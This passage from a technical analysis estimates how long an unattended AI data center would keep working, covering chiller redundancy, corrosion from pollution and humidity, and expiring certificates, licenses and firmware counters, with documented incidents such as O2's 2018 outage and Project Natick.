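The official cause of this failure was human error, but people also fixed it, and CyrusOne added backup cooling afterward. The error was mainly that nobody drained the towers properly. In an unattended building, nobody would drain them in any winter, so the failure is evidence that cooling needs people.

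### Spare chillers with and without repair

Operators call a plant N+1 if it has one more machine than it needs. Take a hall that needs four chillers and has five, all of them running. Each fails at a rate λ per year. The first failure comes after 1/(5λ) years on average, and the next after another 1/(4λ), because only four are left. Without repair, cooling therefore falls below need after an average of

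1/(5λ) + 1/(4λ) = 0.45/λ

With repair, there is a shortage only if another chiller fails before a technician has fixed the first. If repairs finish at a rate μ per year, the average time until that happens is

(9λ + μ) / (20λ²)

The Army's survey gives λ = 0.118 for chillers of all types and an average repair time of 12.6 hours, so μ is about 694. The repair time excludes waiting for parts and technicians, so the table also includes a week-long repair.

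| Plant | Average time until cooling falls below need |
| --- | --- |
| Repair in 12.6 hours | 2,500 years |
| Repair in a week | 190 years |
| No repair, normal failure rate | 3.8 years |
| No repair, three times the rate | 15 months |
| No repair, seven times the rate | 6.5 months |

Repair makes redundancy much more effective. Without repair, a sixth chiller would add only 1.4 years at the normal failure rate, and less than six months at three times that rate.

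The 2,500-year estimate is unrealistic for a real plant because the formula assumes that chillers fail independently. At Australia East, five chillers stopped within two minutes. According to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*, spare chillers often share things such as controls, pipes, power feeds and operating procedures.

Suppose such an event stops all the chillers once every ten years on average, and only a person can restart them. A staffed plant would lose cooling for some hours each time, but an unattended one would never recover. Its average running time would fall from 3.8 years to 2.9 at the normal failure rate, and from 15 months to 14 at three times that rate. If such an event happened once a year, the 15 months would fall to about seven and a half.

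The hall can keep running part of its load even when it has too few working chillers to cool all of it. If three of the four chillers it needs still work, it can cool three-quarters of the load, provided software switches off the other quarter quickly enough. At three times the normal failure rate, the chillers could cool at least half the load for an average of 3.6 years, assuming no single failure disables several of them. An estimate that treats the first shortage as the end of the data center is therefore too pessimistic for a site with good load control.

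### Outages that people cause

Removing the staff would also prevent some outages. In a survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, 92% of operators said human error was at least a minor contributor to their major outages over the past three years. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that the most common problem, which 59% cited, was staff not following procedures.

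That doesn't mean an empty building would avoid 92% of outages, because the figure includes outages to which human error contributed only slightly. "Not following procedures" also covers jobs that people left undone, as at CyrusOne, as well as jobs they did wrong, and insufficient staff counts as human error too. On the other hand, Donnellan and colleagues point out that operators usually record a UPS or generator failure as a power problem rather than human error, even when it began with a mistake during testing or maintenance.

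An unattended building might run better than usual for the first few weeks, because nobody would be opening cabinets or changing settings. The Department of the Army describes a similar pattern in its survey of sites that do too little maintenance. Their availability is high at first, because they rarely shut machines down for service, but reliability falls as the equipment ages.

Safety systems could also end this period early. The share of outages that operators blame on fire suppression rose by six percentage points in a year, and Donnellan and colleagues suggest accidental activation as one reason. If a sprinkler went off by mistake, nobody would be there to close the valve or dry the servers.

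### How long the cooling would last

The figures below are judgments for the powered but unattended case. They give the time until the building can no longer cool half of its original load. They exclude damage from polluted air, which the next section covers.

| Cooling design | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chillers with cooling towers | 1 month | 9 months | 3 years |
| Chillers with closed loops and fans | 1 month | 18 months | 4 years |
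| Dry coolers without chillers | 6 months | 3 years | 7 years |

For both designs with chillers, the low figure assumes that a voltage dip soon stops machines that only a person can restart. The central figure for towers is lower because water treatment chemicals would run out and scale would build up. A site with dry coolers has fewer machines that can fail, and the coolant or the pumps are more likely to limit how long it runs. In a hot climate, even new dry coolers may not handle the full load in summer.

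## Allowing for dust, corrosive gas and humidity

Even when the cooling works, air carries dust, salt, moisture and corrosive gases onto the circuit boards. In a sealed, liquid-cooled hall in a clean area, this probably makes little difference in the first five years. In a hall that draws in humid or polluted outside air, it could triple the failure rate. (In total absence it hardly matters, because the power would fail long before anything corroded.)

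### How air damages a circuit board

Dust blocks filters and heat sinks, so the chips get less cooling. Most dust does no chemical harm, according to ASHRAE's *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers* (2009).

Salty dust is worse because, above a certain humidity that depends on the salt, it absorbs enough water to become a conducting solution. Current then leaks between neighboring wires, and metal ions can drift through the solution and form a bridge that shorts the board. ASHRAE recommends keeping relative humidity below 60% for this reason. That may not be low enough for dust containing chloride. *Effects of Gaseous and Particulate Contaminants on Information Technology Equipment Reliability* (Saini, Shah and colleagues) reports that such dust can form a conducting film at 40%. Strong winds can carry sea salt 10 kilometers or more inland.

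Sulfur gases turn silver into silver sulfide, which takes up more space and can crack the part's protective coating. More gas then gets in, until the silver is gone and the circuit is broken. Titan's resistors failed through this kind of corrosion, which doesn't need moisture. On copper, the sulfide can creep across the board until it touches another conductor and causes a short circuit. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, partly blames the rise in such failures on the removal of lead from circuit boards, because lead-based finishes resisted corrosion well.

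Corrosion is hard to predict from the level of any one gas. Hydrogen sulfide or sulfur dioxide alone does little damage, but either becomes very corrosive when mixed with nitrogen dioxide or ozone.

Zinc whiskers, tiny metal crystals that grow under some raised-floor tiles, would cause less trouble in an empty building because they mostly reach the servers when somebody lifts a tile or pulls a cable.

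### Why warmer air can be safer

Relative humidity is the amount of water vapor in the air as a percentage of the most the air could hold at that temperature. Warm air can hold more, so heating air without adding water lowers its relative humidity. At one Microsoft data center, air entered the servers at 19.9°C and 44% relative humidity. By the time it reached the disks at the back, it had warmed to about 42°C and its relative humidity had dropped to 13%.

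That example comes from Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters*, who model how much faster corrosion runs when conditions change from a baseline b to new conditions e:

exp[(Ea / k) × (1/Tb − 1/Te)] × exp[c × (RHe − RHb)]

The first factor is the Arrhenius factor from the section on derating, with an activation energy of 0.46 eV. In the second factor, RH is relative humidity in percent, and c is 0.046 based on copper corrosion measurements or 0.065 based on disk failures.

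Warming air from 20°C to 30°C without adding water lowers its relative humidity from 60% to about 33%. The higher temperature speeds corrosion by a factor of 1.8, but the lower humidity slows it by a factor of 3.4 to 5.8, so the net rate is a third to a half of the original.

The model may even overestimate the harm from warm air. ASHRAE's *Controlling Data Centers' Air Pollution, Environmental Control to Ensure Equipment, Systems Reliability* (2020) describes laboratory tests in which copper corroded less at 28°C than at 21°C with the humidity held at 50%, possibly because less gas stuck to the warmer metal. At 80% humidity, copper corroded significantly whatever the mix of pollutants. Humidity made little difference to silver, which corroded significantly only when the air contained hydrogen sulfide.

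An AI system running an unattended building should therefore let the air get warmer rather than more humid. Warmer air would make the chips age faster in an air-cooled hall, but it would have much less effect in a liquid-cooled hall, where the chips' temperature depends mainly on the coolant.

### Test coupons and ASHRAE's limits

Operators measure corrosion with *coupons*, small strips of copper and silver that they leave in front of a rack for a month. A laboratory then passes a current through each strip to turn the corrosion back into metal, and calculates the thickness of the corroded layer from how long this takes. The thickness is given in angstroms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter.

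ASHRAE's corrosion limits are 300 Å a month for copper and 200 Å for silver. They match the mildest class in ISA-71.04-2013, a standard for industrial electronics. Awe, Shah and colleagues reproduce the standard in *Experimental Description of Information Technology Equipment Reliability Exposed to a Data Center*.

| Class | Copper, Å per month | Silver, Å per month | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
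| G1, mild | Under 300 | Under 200 | Corrosion doesn't affect reliability |
| G2, moderate | 300–1,000 | 200–1,000 | Measurable, and may matter |
| G3, harsh | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000–2,000 | Damage is very likely |
| GX, severe | 2,000 or more | 2,000 or more | Only specially protected equipment survives |

These classes are a weak guide to failure rates. IBM surveyed 31 data centers where equipment had failed from corrosion, and in about four of them silver was corroding at only 100–200 Å a month, within today's limit. For *Corrosion coupons may not be useful for predicting data center equipment failure*, Han, Coles and colleagues (2011) put coupons in 20 US data centers and two in India. At one site silver corroded at 1,500 to 4,600 Å a month, but the operator reported no unusual failures.

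Coupon readings are also imprecise. Two readings from the same data center had a 20–30% chance of differing by more than a factor of two. Among four coupons that never left their sealed bags, the highest silver reading was more than five times the lowest.

Han and colleagues suggest that corrosion at these rates may take longer to cause a failure than operators normally keep their equipment. But equipment in an unattended data center stays until it fails, so corrosion would have more time to damage it. The extra time matters more for silver than for copper, because in ASHRAE's tests silver corrosion continued at a steady pace while copper corrosion slowed as the corroded layer thickened. At the limit of 200 Å a month, silver would build up 2.4 micrometers of corrosion in ten years.

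### Servers cooled with outside air

Intel ran the best-known trial of servers in uncontrolled air. From October 2007 to August 2008, it kept 900 servers in a trailer in New Mexico. Half got outside air through a household filter, and the other half got recirculated air from an air conditioner. In the half with outside air, humidity ranged from 4% to over 90%, and fine dust covered the servers.

Data Center Knowledge reports that 4.46% of the servers failed on the outside-air side and 2.45% on the other. Intel saw no consistent increase, partly because its main data center at the site had a failure rate of 3.83%. But the two halves of the trailer are more comparable, and the outside-air half had 1.8 times the failure rate of the other. That is about 20 failures versus 11. If outside air made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time, so the trial can't rule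 out either no effect or a doubling of the failure rate.

In a smaller trial with dirtier air, Awe and colleagues ran 120 servers for 6,232 hours in an industrial area of Dallas, where silver corroded at 233 to 363 Å a month (class G2). No server failed, but the trial covered only 85 server-years, so the true failure rate could have been as high as 3.5% a year. The servers were also donated, so their earlier history is uncertain.

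Two of the seven power distribution units at the site failed. Awe and colleagues rule out corrosion but think moisture may have contributed, since there was rust on a screw and signs of condensation. A count of failed servers wouldn't include these failures, even though a failed distribution unit cuts power to every server plugged into it.

### A million disks in nine data centers

In the largest field study, Manousakis and colleagues followed 1.07 million disks at nine Microsoft data centers for 1.5 to 4 years. They counted a disk as failed at the first error that needed a technician, so not all failures were permanent.

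| Data centers | Cooling | Disk failures per hundred per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two dry sites | Chillers | 1.5 and 2.0 |
| Two dry sites | Cooling towers, with chillers when needed | 2.1 and 2.3 |
| One cool, dry site | Outside air | 1.8 |
| Four hot, humid sites | Outside air | 3.1 to 5.4 |

Outside air did little harm where it was dry. The humid sites differed from the others in more than humidity, but the types of failure also point to corrosion. A disk's moving parts sit in a sealed case, while its controller board and connector are exposed to the air. For the most common disk models, the exposed parts caused 66% of failures at one humid site and 33% at a dry one. Multiplying these shares by the sites' overall failure rates gives about 2.0 failures of exposed parts per hundred disks per year at the humid site and 0.7 at the dry one, or about three times as many at the humid site.

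The timing of disk failures at that humid site is further evidence. The daily failure rate rose to four or five times its earlier level for three months in the disks' second summer, with no similar rise in the first, and technicians found corrosion on the failed disks. This suggests that the damage builds up unnoticed until parts start to fail. If so, a trial as short as Intel's could easily miss it.

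Accelerators also have exposed boards and connectors, so a threefold increase is a sensible starting point for them. It is a guess, because the study doesn't give separate figures for processors or power supplies at humid and dry sites.

### Prineville, 2011

Condensation can damage equipment in minutes, whereas corrosion takes years. It forms on any surface colder than the *dew point*, the temperature at which water vapor in the air starts to turn liquid.

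Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, has no chillers. It draws in outside air and sprays water into it when the air is too hot or dry. In the summer of 2011, a programming error in the controls closed the outside-air dampers completely, according to Facebook's own account, *Learning Lessons at the Prineville Data Center* (Open Compute Project, 2011). The building began recirculating its own exhaust, which was hot and dry, so the sprayers turned on fully. The air reaching the servers rose above 27°C and 95% humidity. Many servers rebooted, and a few shut down because their power supplies had failed.

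Facebook then reproduced the conditions in a test chamber, warming very humid air from 15°C to 30°C in ten minutes. Water dripped from the metal chassis, which warmed more slowly than the air and stayed below the dew point. The motherboard and the power supply's circuit board stayed dry because they were warm. Facebook concluded that the staff had probably blown droplets onto the power supply boards when they increased the airflow to fix the problem.

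The incident became known as rain inside a data center after a Facebook executive described getting a call about a cloud in the building (Gizmodo's *Facebook's Data Center Humidity "Challenge" Was Indoor Rain*). People wrote the faulty program and may have made the damage worse, but they also corrected the program and coated the vulnerable parts. An AI system could correct the program, but it could not coat the circuit boards. A bigger danger for an unattended site would be restarting after a long outage, when warm, humid air could reach servers that had gone cold.

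### Corrosion in polluted cities

Reports from heavily polluted places are alarming but contain few numbers. Appell (2013) quotes an article about sulfur damage in China and India in which an Intel scientist described opening servers and finding blackish material on every surface. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Asian Coal-Fired Smog Is Corroding Server Farms*, on a blog that Intel sponsored, adds that damaged boards were being returned to Intel. Neither article gives a failure rate. Engineered Systems describes an internet provider's data center where the equipment vendor blamed most of the failures on sulfur creep corrosion, probably from traffic fumes.

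In *Air-Side Economizer Cooling Is Safe for Most California Data Centers* (2011), Coles, Han and colleagues report that all the corrosion failures they knew of were in developing countries or near strong sources of corrosive gas. All were also in closed data centers, which take in only a little fresh air. Closing a building to outside air therefore reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

Laboratory tests give a rough idea of the timescale. Saini and colleagues describe one in which corrosion crept across the surface of chip packages within eight days, which by one conversion corresponds to about four years in industrial air. They also note that there are too few statistics linking pollution levels to failure rates in data centers.

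### What liquid cooling leaves exposed

All of these field records come from air-cooled equipment, so they don't directly cover the newest AI racks, which use liquid cooling. But a liquid-cooled 140-kilowatt rack still releases about 21 kilowatts of heat into the air, nearly twice the total heat of a typical rack. Unless the rack is fully sealed, a lot of air flows past its memory, power boards and connectors. Storage and network switches may be entirely air-cooled, as Fairwater's storage is.

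Exposure to dust and corrosive gas depends mainly on where a hall's air comes from. A hall cooled with outside air constantly draws in new pollutants. A sealed hall recirculates the same air, so dust settles or gets caught in filters, and corrosive gases are used up as they react with surfaces. Only leaks and a small supply of fresh air bring in more. Microsoft has gone further by sealing servers in nitrogen under the sea.

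Liquid cooling can also cause condensation. If the air in the hall is at 30°C and 80% humidity, its dew point is about 26°C, and water will condense on pipes carrying coolant at 20°C. Software can prevent this by raising the coolant temperature, as long as the humidity sensors still work.

### After the filters clog

In an outside-air hall, the dust filters would probably clog first. The fans can compensate only up to a point, after which the operator has to reduce the load. If the pressure tears the filter or opens a gap around its frame, unfiltered air gets in. A pressure sensor can detect both the clogging and the leak, but nobody would be there to change the filter.

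Ordinary dust filters don't stop gases. Some polluted sites use chemical filters, which work until their material is used up and then let the gas through without any change in airflow. A sealed hall needs less filtering, but its outdoor radiators would still collect dust and pollen.

If the air handlers stop while the racks keep running, a sealed hall loses the slight overpressure that keeps outside air from seeping in. Heat from the racks then gives some protection by lowering the relative humidity. Warming outside air from 20°C to 35°C, for example, would cut its relative humidity from 80% to about 33%. Racks that are switched off, in a cooler part of the building, or under a leaking roof don't get this protection.

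### How much to add to the estimate

The table multiplies the central failure rates, 2% a year for GPUs and 3% for a server's shared parts, by an allowance for contamination. It shows the percentage of GPUs that would be usable after five years if no parts were swapped, assuming that power and cooling still work and nothing has begun to wear out.

| Site | Sealed and liquid-cooled | Cooled with outside air |
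| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean and dry | No change (78%) | 1.2 times (74%) |
| Dusty but dry | 1.1 times (76%) | 1.5 times (69%) |
| Polluted or humid | 1.5 times (69%) | 3 times (47%) |

The multiplier of 3 comes from the exposed parts of Microsoft's disks, and the 1.5 for dusty outside air is a compromise between no effect and the 1.8 in Intel's trailer. The other multipliers are judgments. All of the field data come from buildings where people were still maintaining the equipment, so the multiplier for the worst combination could be as high as six, which would leave 22% of the GPUs usable.

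There is very little evidence beyond about three years. Microsoft replaced its servers every three years, and its data from the four humid sites covered at most two. If silver corrosion eventually causes the boards to fail, failures would cluster late in life instead of occurring at a constant rate. For a polluted site, an estimate beyond five years should therefore use the short typical life of 7 years from the section on wear-out. The estimate should not shorten that figure further, because it comes from Titan and already reflects the sulfur damage there.

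## Listing the certificates, licenses and firmware that would lapse

An expiry date or a faulty counter can stop thousands of healthy machines at once, whereas corrosion and wear usually disable machines a few at a time. Most of these lapses block access, updates or management but leave the chips computing. If a running job then crashes, it may be impossible to restart.

### Certificates for public websites

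A *digital certificate* is a file that ties a name, such as a web address, to a cryptographic key for a limited time. A certificate authority, an organization that other computers trust, signs the file. When one machine connects to another, it checks the signature, the name and the dates, and normally refuses the connection if the certificate has expired. Expiry does no damage, and a new certificate usually fixes the problem.

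The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for public website certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The limit drops to 200 days for certificates issued from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027, and 47 days from March 15, 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). The first step took effect on schedule, according to Hicks in *47-Day TLS Certificates*.

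Few people want to renew certificates by hand every 47 days, so the change gives operators a reason to automate renewal. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* recommends ACME, a protocol that lets software request and renew certificates automatically.

Shorter certificate lifetimes help an unattended site while the certificate authorities keep working, because renewal is less likely to depend on somebody remembering it, but they hurt the site if the authorities stop. Under today's limit, a server that renews its certificate when a third of the lifetime is left would have between 67 and 200 days remaining when the authority stops. From 2029, it would have between 16 and 47 days.

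The ballot also cuts how long an authority can rely on an earlier check of who controls a web address, from 398 days to 10. A site that lost its address would therefore be unable to renew its certificate after ten days at most. Certificates can also end early, because the Forum's rules require authorities to revoke them within 24 hours in some circumstances.

### Certificates inside the cluster

The Forum's rules apply only to servers that people reach through the internet. GPUs don't need web certificates to compute, but the software that assigns them work often needs internal certificates.

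Many AI sites assign jobs to servers with a program called Kubernetes. Its standard installer creates certificates that last one year, signed by an internal authority whose own certificate lasts ten. Upgrading Kubernetes renews the one-year certificates, so staff who upgrade every few months may never notice the expiry dates. If the staff left and the upgrades stopped, these certificates would expire within a year.

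Programs that were already running would generally continue, but Kubernetes could no longer start jobs or move them to other servers. Large training jobs would fail first. Meta's Llama 3 run had an unplanned interruption about every three hours, so a job of that size would soon stop and not restart. A copy of a model answering requests on one server might run for weeks or months.

The operator issues these certificates itself, so software could renew them for years without any outside organization, provided somebody set that up before leaving.

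A wrong clock can have the same effect as an expired certificate. If the battery that runs a server's clock is dead, the server may restart with a date years in the past. Until it gets the right time from the network, it rejects valid certificates because their start dates seem to be in the future.

### Domain names and the root of the internet

A company registers a domain name for one to ten years. Most registrars renew it automatically if the payment goes through, but payment cards typically expire within about five years. If the registration lapses, the computers behind the domain keep running, but the public address stops working and its certificates can't be renewed.

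The internet's naming system starts from the *root records*, which list the servers responsible for endings such as .com. Digital signatures protect these records against forgery. Most of the signatures last about two weeks, and software at Verisign, the company that publishes the records, renews them.

One step still requires people to sign Verisign's signing keys with a master key. Staff and volunteers meet about every three months at one of two guarded sites in the United States to produce signatures for the following quarter. In 2020, ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, produced nine months of signatures in one session in case the pandemic prevented the next meetings.

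If the meetings stopped without such preparation, the signatures would expire after roughly two to five months. Computers that check them would then reject public names, even if every server were working. Machines in one data center could still find each other if the site ran its own name service. In the powered but unattended case, people elsewhere would presumably keep holding the meetings.

### GPU software licenses

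Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines, requires contact with a license server. Each virtual machine borrows a license, by default for one day, and renews it well before it expires. Ordinary calculations on a data-center GPU don't require a license server.

If the virtual machine can't reach the license server, it keeps its license until the loan ends. After that, the GPU slows down and some programs may not run. A virtual machine that restarts without a license runs at full speed for about 20 minutes before the restrictions begin.

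An operator can keep the license server in its own building, so losing the internet connection would do no immediate harm. The subscription still ends after a few years unless somebody pays Nvidia. This kind of license probably affects only a small share of the world's AI computing, because large training clusters usually give each job whole GPUs.

### What happened when the Secure Boot certificates expired

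Secure Boot makes a computer's firmware load the operating system's startup program only if the program is signed with a key the firmware trusts. Most PCs and many servers use Microsoft certificates for this, and the originals date from 2011.

The first of Microsoft's four Secure Boot certificates expired on June 24, 2026, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026). All four had expired by late October, according to Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026). Most AI servers run Linux, and Monitor's Slovenian report *Prihodnji teden bodo potekli certifikati za zagon računalnikov* (2026) notes that older Linux machines needed the replacement certificates too.

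Computers without the 2023 replacement certificates kept starting, because the firmware generally checks whether the signature is genuine and ignores the certificate's expiry date. However, they no longer get patches for the startup process or new entries on the list of startup programs to block. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) also describes the effect as a limit on future protection.

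The expiry could still stop a server from starting in one case. If an operator installs a startup program signed only with the 2023 key on a machine that trusts only the 2011 keys, the machine will refuse to load it. An unattended site that never changed its startup software would avoid this problem.

### A certificate that cut off 25 million customers

Some expired certificates do stop equipment. At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, data services failed across the network of O2, a British mobile operator. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the UK regulator Ofcom, traces the failure to software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson that managed connections as customers moved around. The software failed when a certificate inside it expired. Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the program, so O2 could not renew it separately.

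O2's outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of its direct customers. Its incident team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix with Ericsson. O2 then restored service in stages, because reconnecting everyone at once might have overloaded the network. The same fault affected operators in an estimated 11 countries, according to Tech Monitor (2018).

bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks* adds that, according to engineers working on the problem, the expired certificate also blocked remote administration, so that somebody had to upgrade each system in person. That claim doesn't appear in Ofcom's account. If it is right, software could not have repaired an unattended network even with the correct fix in hand.

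O2 had tested the software before accepting it. Ofcom found the tests robust but not designed to catch this kind of error. Ericsson had never told O2 about the certificate, so a list of known expiry dates would not have included it.

### Drives that fail at a fixed age

In November 2019, a supplier told the server maker HPE that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years and 270 days. A signed 16-bit counter can only count up to 32,767, so the firmware was probably storing the hours in a variable that was too small. Three months later, HPE heard of a separate defect that stopped other drives at 40,000 hours, or about 4.6 years. That number isn't near a counter limit, so the mistake was probably a different one.

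StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019) reprints HPE's first warning that an affected drive would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, losing its data, and that drives put into service together would probably fail almost simultaneously. RAID, which spreads data over several drives so that it survives the loss of one or two, would not protect against this.

All SSDs with the defect would fail in the same 3.7 years, compared with between 0.8% and 4.4% of SSDs at the ordinary failure rates in the section on stranded chips. The GPUs would be intact but might have no operating system to start and no model to load.

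New firmware prevented both failures if the operator installed it in time. Software could do this without anyone entering the building, because HPE supplied scripts that find affected drives and tools that update them across a whole data center. Someone outside the site would still have to discover the defect and write the fix.

Counter defects can also take longer to appear. BugZero, a database of product defects, lists another HPE warning about drives whose data may become inaccessible at 70,000 hours, almost exactly eight years. HPE says this defect is unrelated to the first two and may also be present in other manufacturers' products.

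An operator can reduce the damage by keeping copies of important files on drives of different models and ages. Drives in reserve servers that are switched off also help, because these counters run only while the power is on.

### A GPU tool that hangs after 66 days

The closest known case for accelerators is a bug in nvidia-smi, the standard tool for checking and resetting Nvidia GPUs. Users reported that it hung once a server had run for about 66 days without a reboot.

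The cause is unclear. One programmer suggested that a 32-bit clock counter was overflowing and proposed a change to Nvidia's driver. At 750 ticks a second, such a counter would overflow after 66.3 days. But the driver supports only 64-bit systems, where the counter would take hundreds of millions of years to overflow, and another developer replied that the bug wasn't in that part of the code. NVIDIA's (2026) release notes for a June driver list fixes for B200 faults that slowed down systems, but none for this hang.

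The bug doesn't damage the GPU, and a job may keep running. But a monitoring program that relies on nvidia-smi could no longer check or reset GPUs, so any GPU that needed a reset would stay unusable. The reports tie the hang to uptime, so rebooting each server every two months should prevent it. Without reboots, servers that all started on the same day would hang on the same day.

### A timeline of lapses

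The times below run from the last renewal, reboot or purchase, unless the table gives a date. They apply if nobody prepared for a long absence.

| Time | What lapses | What keeps it going | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | Virtual GPU license loan | License server and a paid subscription | Slows or stops computation on virtual GPUs |
| 2 weeks | Signatures on root records | Verisign's software | Blocks access by public name |
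| 66 days without a reboot | nvidia-smi on affected systems | Scheduled reboots | Blocks monitoring and resets |
| 2–5 months | Signatures on Verisign's keys | People at a guarded site | Blocks access by public name |
| 200 days (47 from 2029) | Public web certificate | Software, an outside authority and a working domain | Blocks outside access |
| 1 year | Kubernetes certificates | Software, if somebody set it up | Blocks new and restarted jobs |
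| 1–10 years | Domain registration | Registrar and payment | Blocks outside access |
| 3.7, 4.6 or 8 years of running | SSDs with a counter defect | Firmware from the manufacturer | Stops computation that needs the drives |
| 15 years | Secure Boot certificates | Updates from Microsoft and the server maker | Blocks security updates only |
| January 19, 2038 | Clocks that count seconds in 32 bits | New software | Varies, and could stop old controllers |
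| Unknown | Hardcoded certificates | New software from the manufacturer | Can stop the equipment |

The 2038 date comes from older programs that store the time as the number of seconds since 1970. Few accelerators installed today will likely still be working then, but a transformer's or chiller's controller could be.

### How much software agents could handle

An AI agent with the operator's passwords could handle most of this list. It could track the dates, renew certificates, reboot servers on schedule and install published firmware. With access to the company's bank account, it could also pay for domains and subscriptions. Many steps are manual today only because nobody has automated them. For example, NVIDIA's *Known Issues* tells operators of its DGX B200 servers to download firmware by hand from a support website, a task an agent can do.

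Even a routine update can require more than an ordinary reboot, though. On the same servers, new firmware for one type of network card loads properly only after a complete power cut, which an agent could arrange only if it could switch the server's power supply remotely.

A bigger difficulty is that an agent can't renew something if the organization that issues it no longer exists. If Nvidia, the certificate authorities and the registrars had all stopped working, money and passwords would be useless. The internal certificates would be the main item on the list that a site could still renew alone. The site would also get no more firmware fixes for most of its equipment, because only the manufacturer can write and sign them.

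Hidden dates are the other serious problem. An agent could look for them by setting the clock forward on a spare test server and seeing what stopped working. This might have exposed the Ericsson certificate, but it would not have found HPE's defect, because the drives kept their own count of hours. If the agent ran on the equipment that failed, it might lose access just when it needed to make the repair.

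The effect on the estimate therefore depends heavily on preparation. If nothing renewed a site's internal certificates, it probably couldn't start new jobs after about a year, however many GPUs still worked. If a capable agent were in charge and outside organizations were still operating, a reasonable guess is a 10% chance (range 2% to 30%) that an expiry or counter defect would disable most of a site within five years. The range is wide because nobody has counted how many sites avoided such defects, and the published cases show only that they exist.

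## Checking the estimate against equipment that ran unattended

Microsoft left 855 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years, and six failed. Even the low estimate for shared parts, under which 1% of servers fail each year, predicts about 18 failures. HPE's first computer on the International Space Station lost nine of its 20 solid-state drives in 1.6 years but kept working.

Comparing a part-by-part estimate with cases like these can reveal two mistakes. The estimate may leave out a kind of failure nobody thought of, and it may include failures that happen only because technicians are around.

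### Project Natick's servers on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick tested whether sealed data centers could run underwater. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, the company lowered a steel tube the size of a shipping container to a depth of 36 meters near the Orkney Islands on June 1, 2018. According to Microsoft, the tube held 12 racks of standard servers in dry nitrogen and drew 240 kilowatts from the local grid. Heat exchangers passed the servers' heat to the sea. Microsoft planned to run it for up to five years without maintenance but raised it on July 9, 2020.

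The comparison group was 135 servers in an ordinary data center on land. The failure counts come from DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, and the rates and 95% intervals are calculated from them the same way as Delta's.

| Servers | Years of server service | Failed | Failures per hundred per year | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seabed | 1,800 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.73 |
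| Land | 284 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.2 to 5.5 |

The servers on land failed 8.4 times as often as those underwater, which matches Microsoft's claim that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. Because so few servers failed, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 30. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference, because if both groups had the same failure rate, at least eight of the 14 failures would be on land only about once in 6,000 trials.

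Other published counts differ slightly. Microsoft says the tube held 864 servers, and ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reported faults in eight of them. These counts would make the seabed rate 0.44% and the ratio about six.

How Microsoft defined a failed server matters more. The tube held 27.6 petabytes of disk storage. If each disk held 10 terabytes (a guess), there were 2,760 disks, and at the lowest failure rate in Microsoft's own study of disks on land, 1.5% a year, nearly 90 would have failed by the end of the test. So either the disks did much better than usual, or a server with a failed disk still counted as working. In the second case, the 0.33% rate covers only servers that became unusable, and it understates how much storage the tube lost.

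Microsoft's researchers thought the failure rate was low mainly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and nobody was there to bump the equipment. DCD also mentions the steady temperature outside. The experiment changed all of these at once, so the counts can't show how much each one helped. An abandoned data center on land would also have nobody bumping the servers, but it would be filled with ordinary air.

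Natick had no repairs or new parts, but it still relied heavily on people. They ran the grid that powered it, and Microsoft's staff monitored it from land. In March 2020 the staff remotely set it to run calculations for Covid-19 research. When a server failed, they took it offline. Microsoft planned to do the same at future underwater sites and replace all the servers about every five years.

Server failures didn't end the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data center division, told DCD that the project had worked but that the company was no longer building undersea data centers. eeNews Europe's *Microsoft cans subsea datacentre project* says that Microsoft had shifted its research toward generative AI. Outside experts interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought the idea had never been practical for businesses. When DCD asked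 Walsh about data centers with robots and no people, she said "we need people" and that Microsoft was looking at robots mainly to move heavy servers.

### HPE's computers on the space station

HPE's Spaceborne Computer-1 was two ordinary servers with no extra protection against radiation. It went up in August 2017 for a one-year test but stayed for 615 days because the cargo schedule changed (Smith, 2019, *Supercomputing in Space*). It ran for about 150 times the longest life anyone had publicly predicted, which was four days according to HPE's Mark Fernandez, quoted in Tech Briefs' *Cutting Edge Computing Goes Spaceborne*.

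Some parts did fail, though. The Register's *HPE's Eng Lim Goh on spaceborne computers, NASA medals* (2019) gives the counts in the table. The failure rates are calculated with the survival formula, because a drive that has failed can't fail again.

| Part | Number | Failed in 1.6 years | Failures per hundred per year | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid-state drive | 20 | 9 | 37 | 16 to 72 |
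| Power supply | 4 | 1 | 18 | 0.4 to over 100 |

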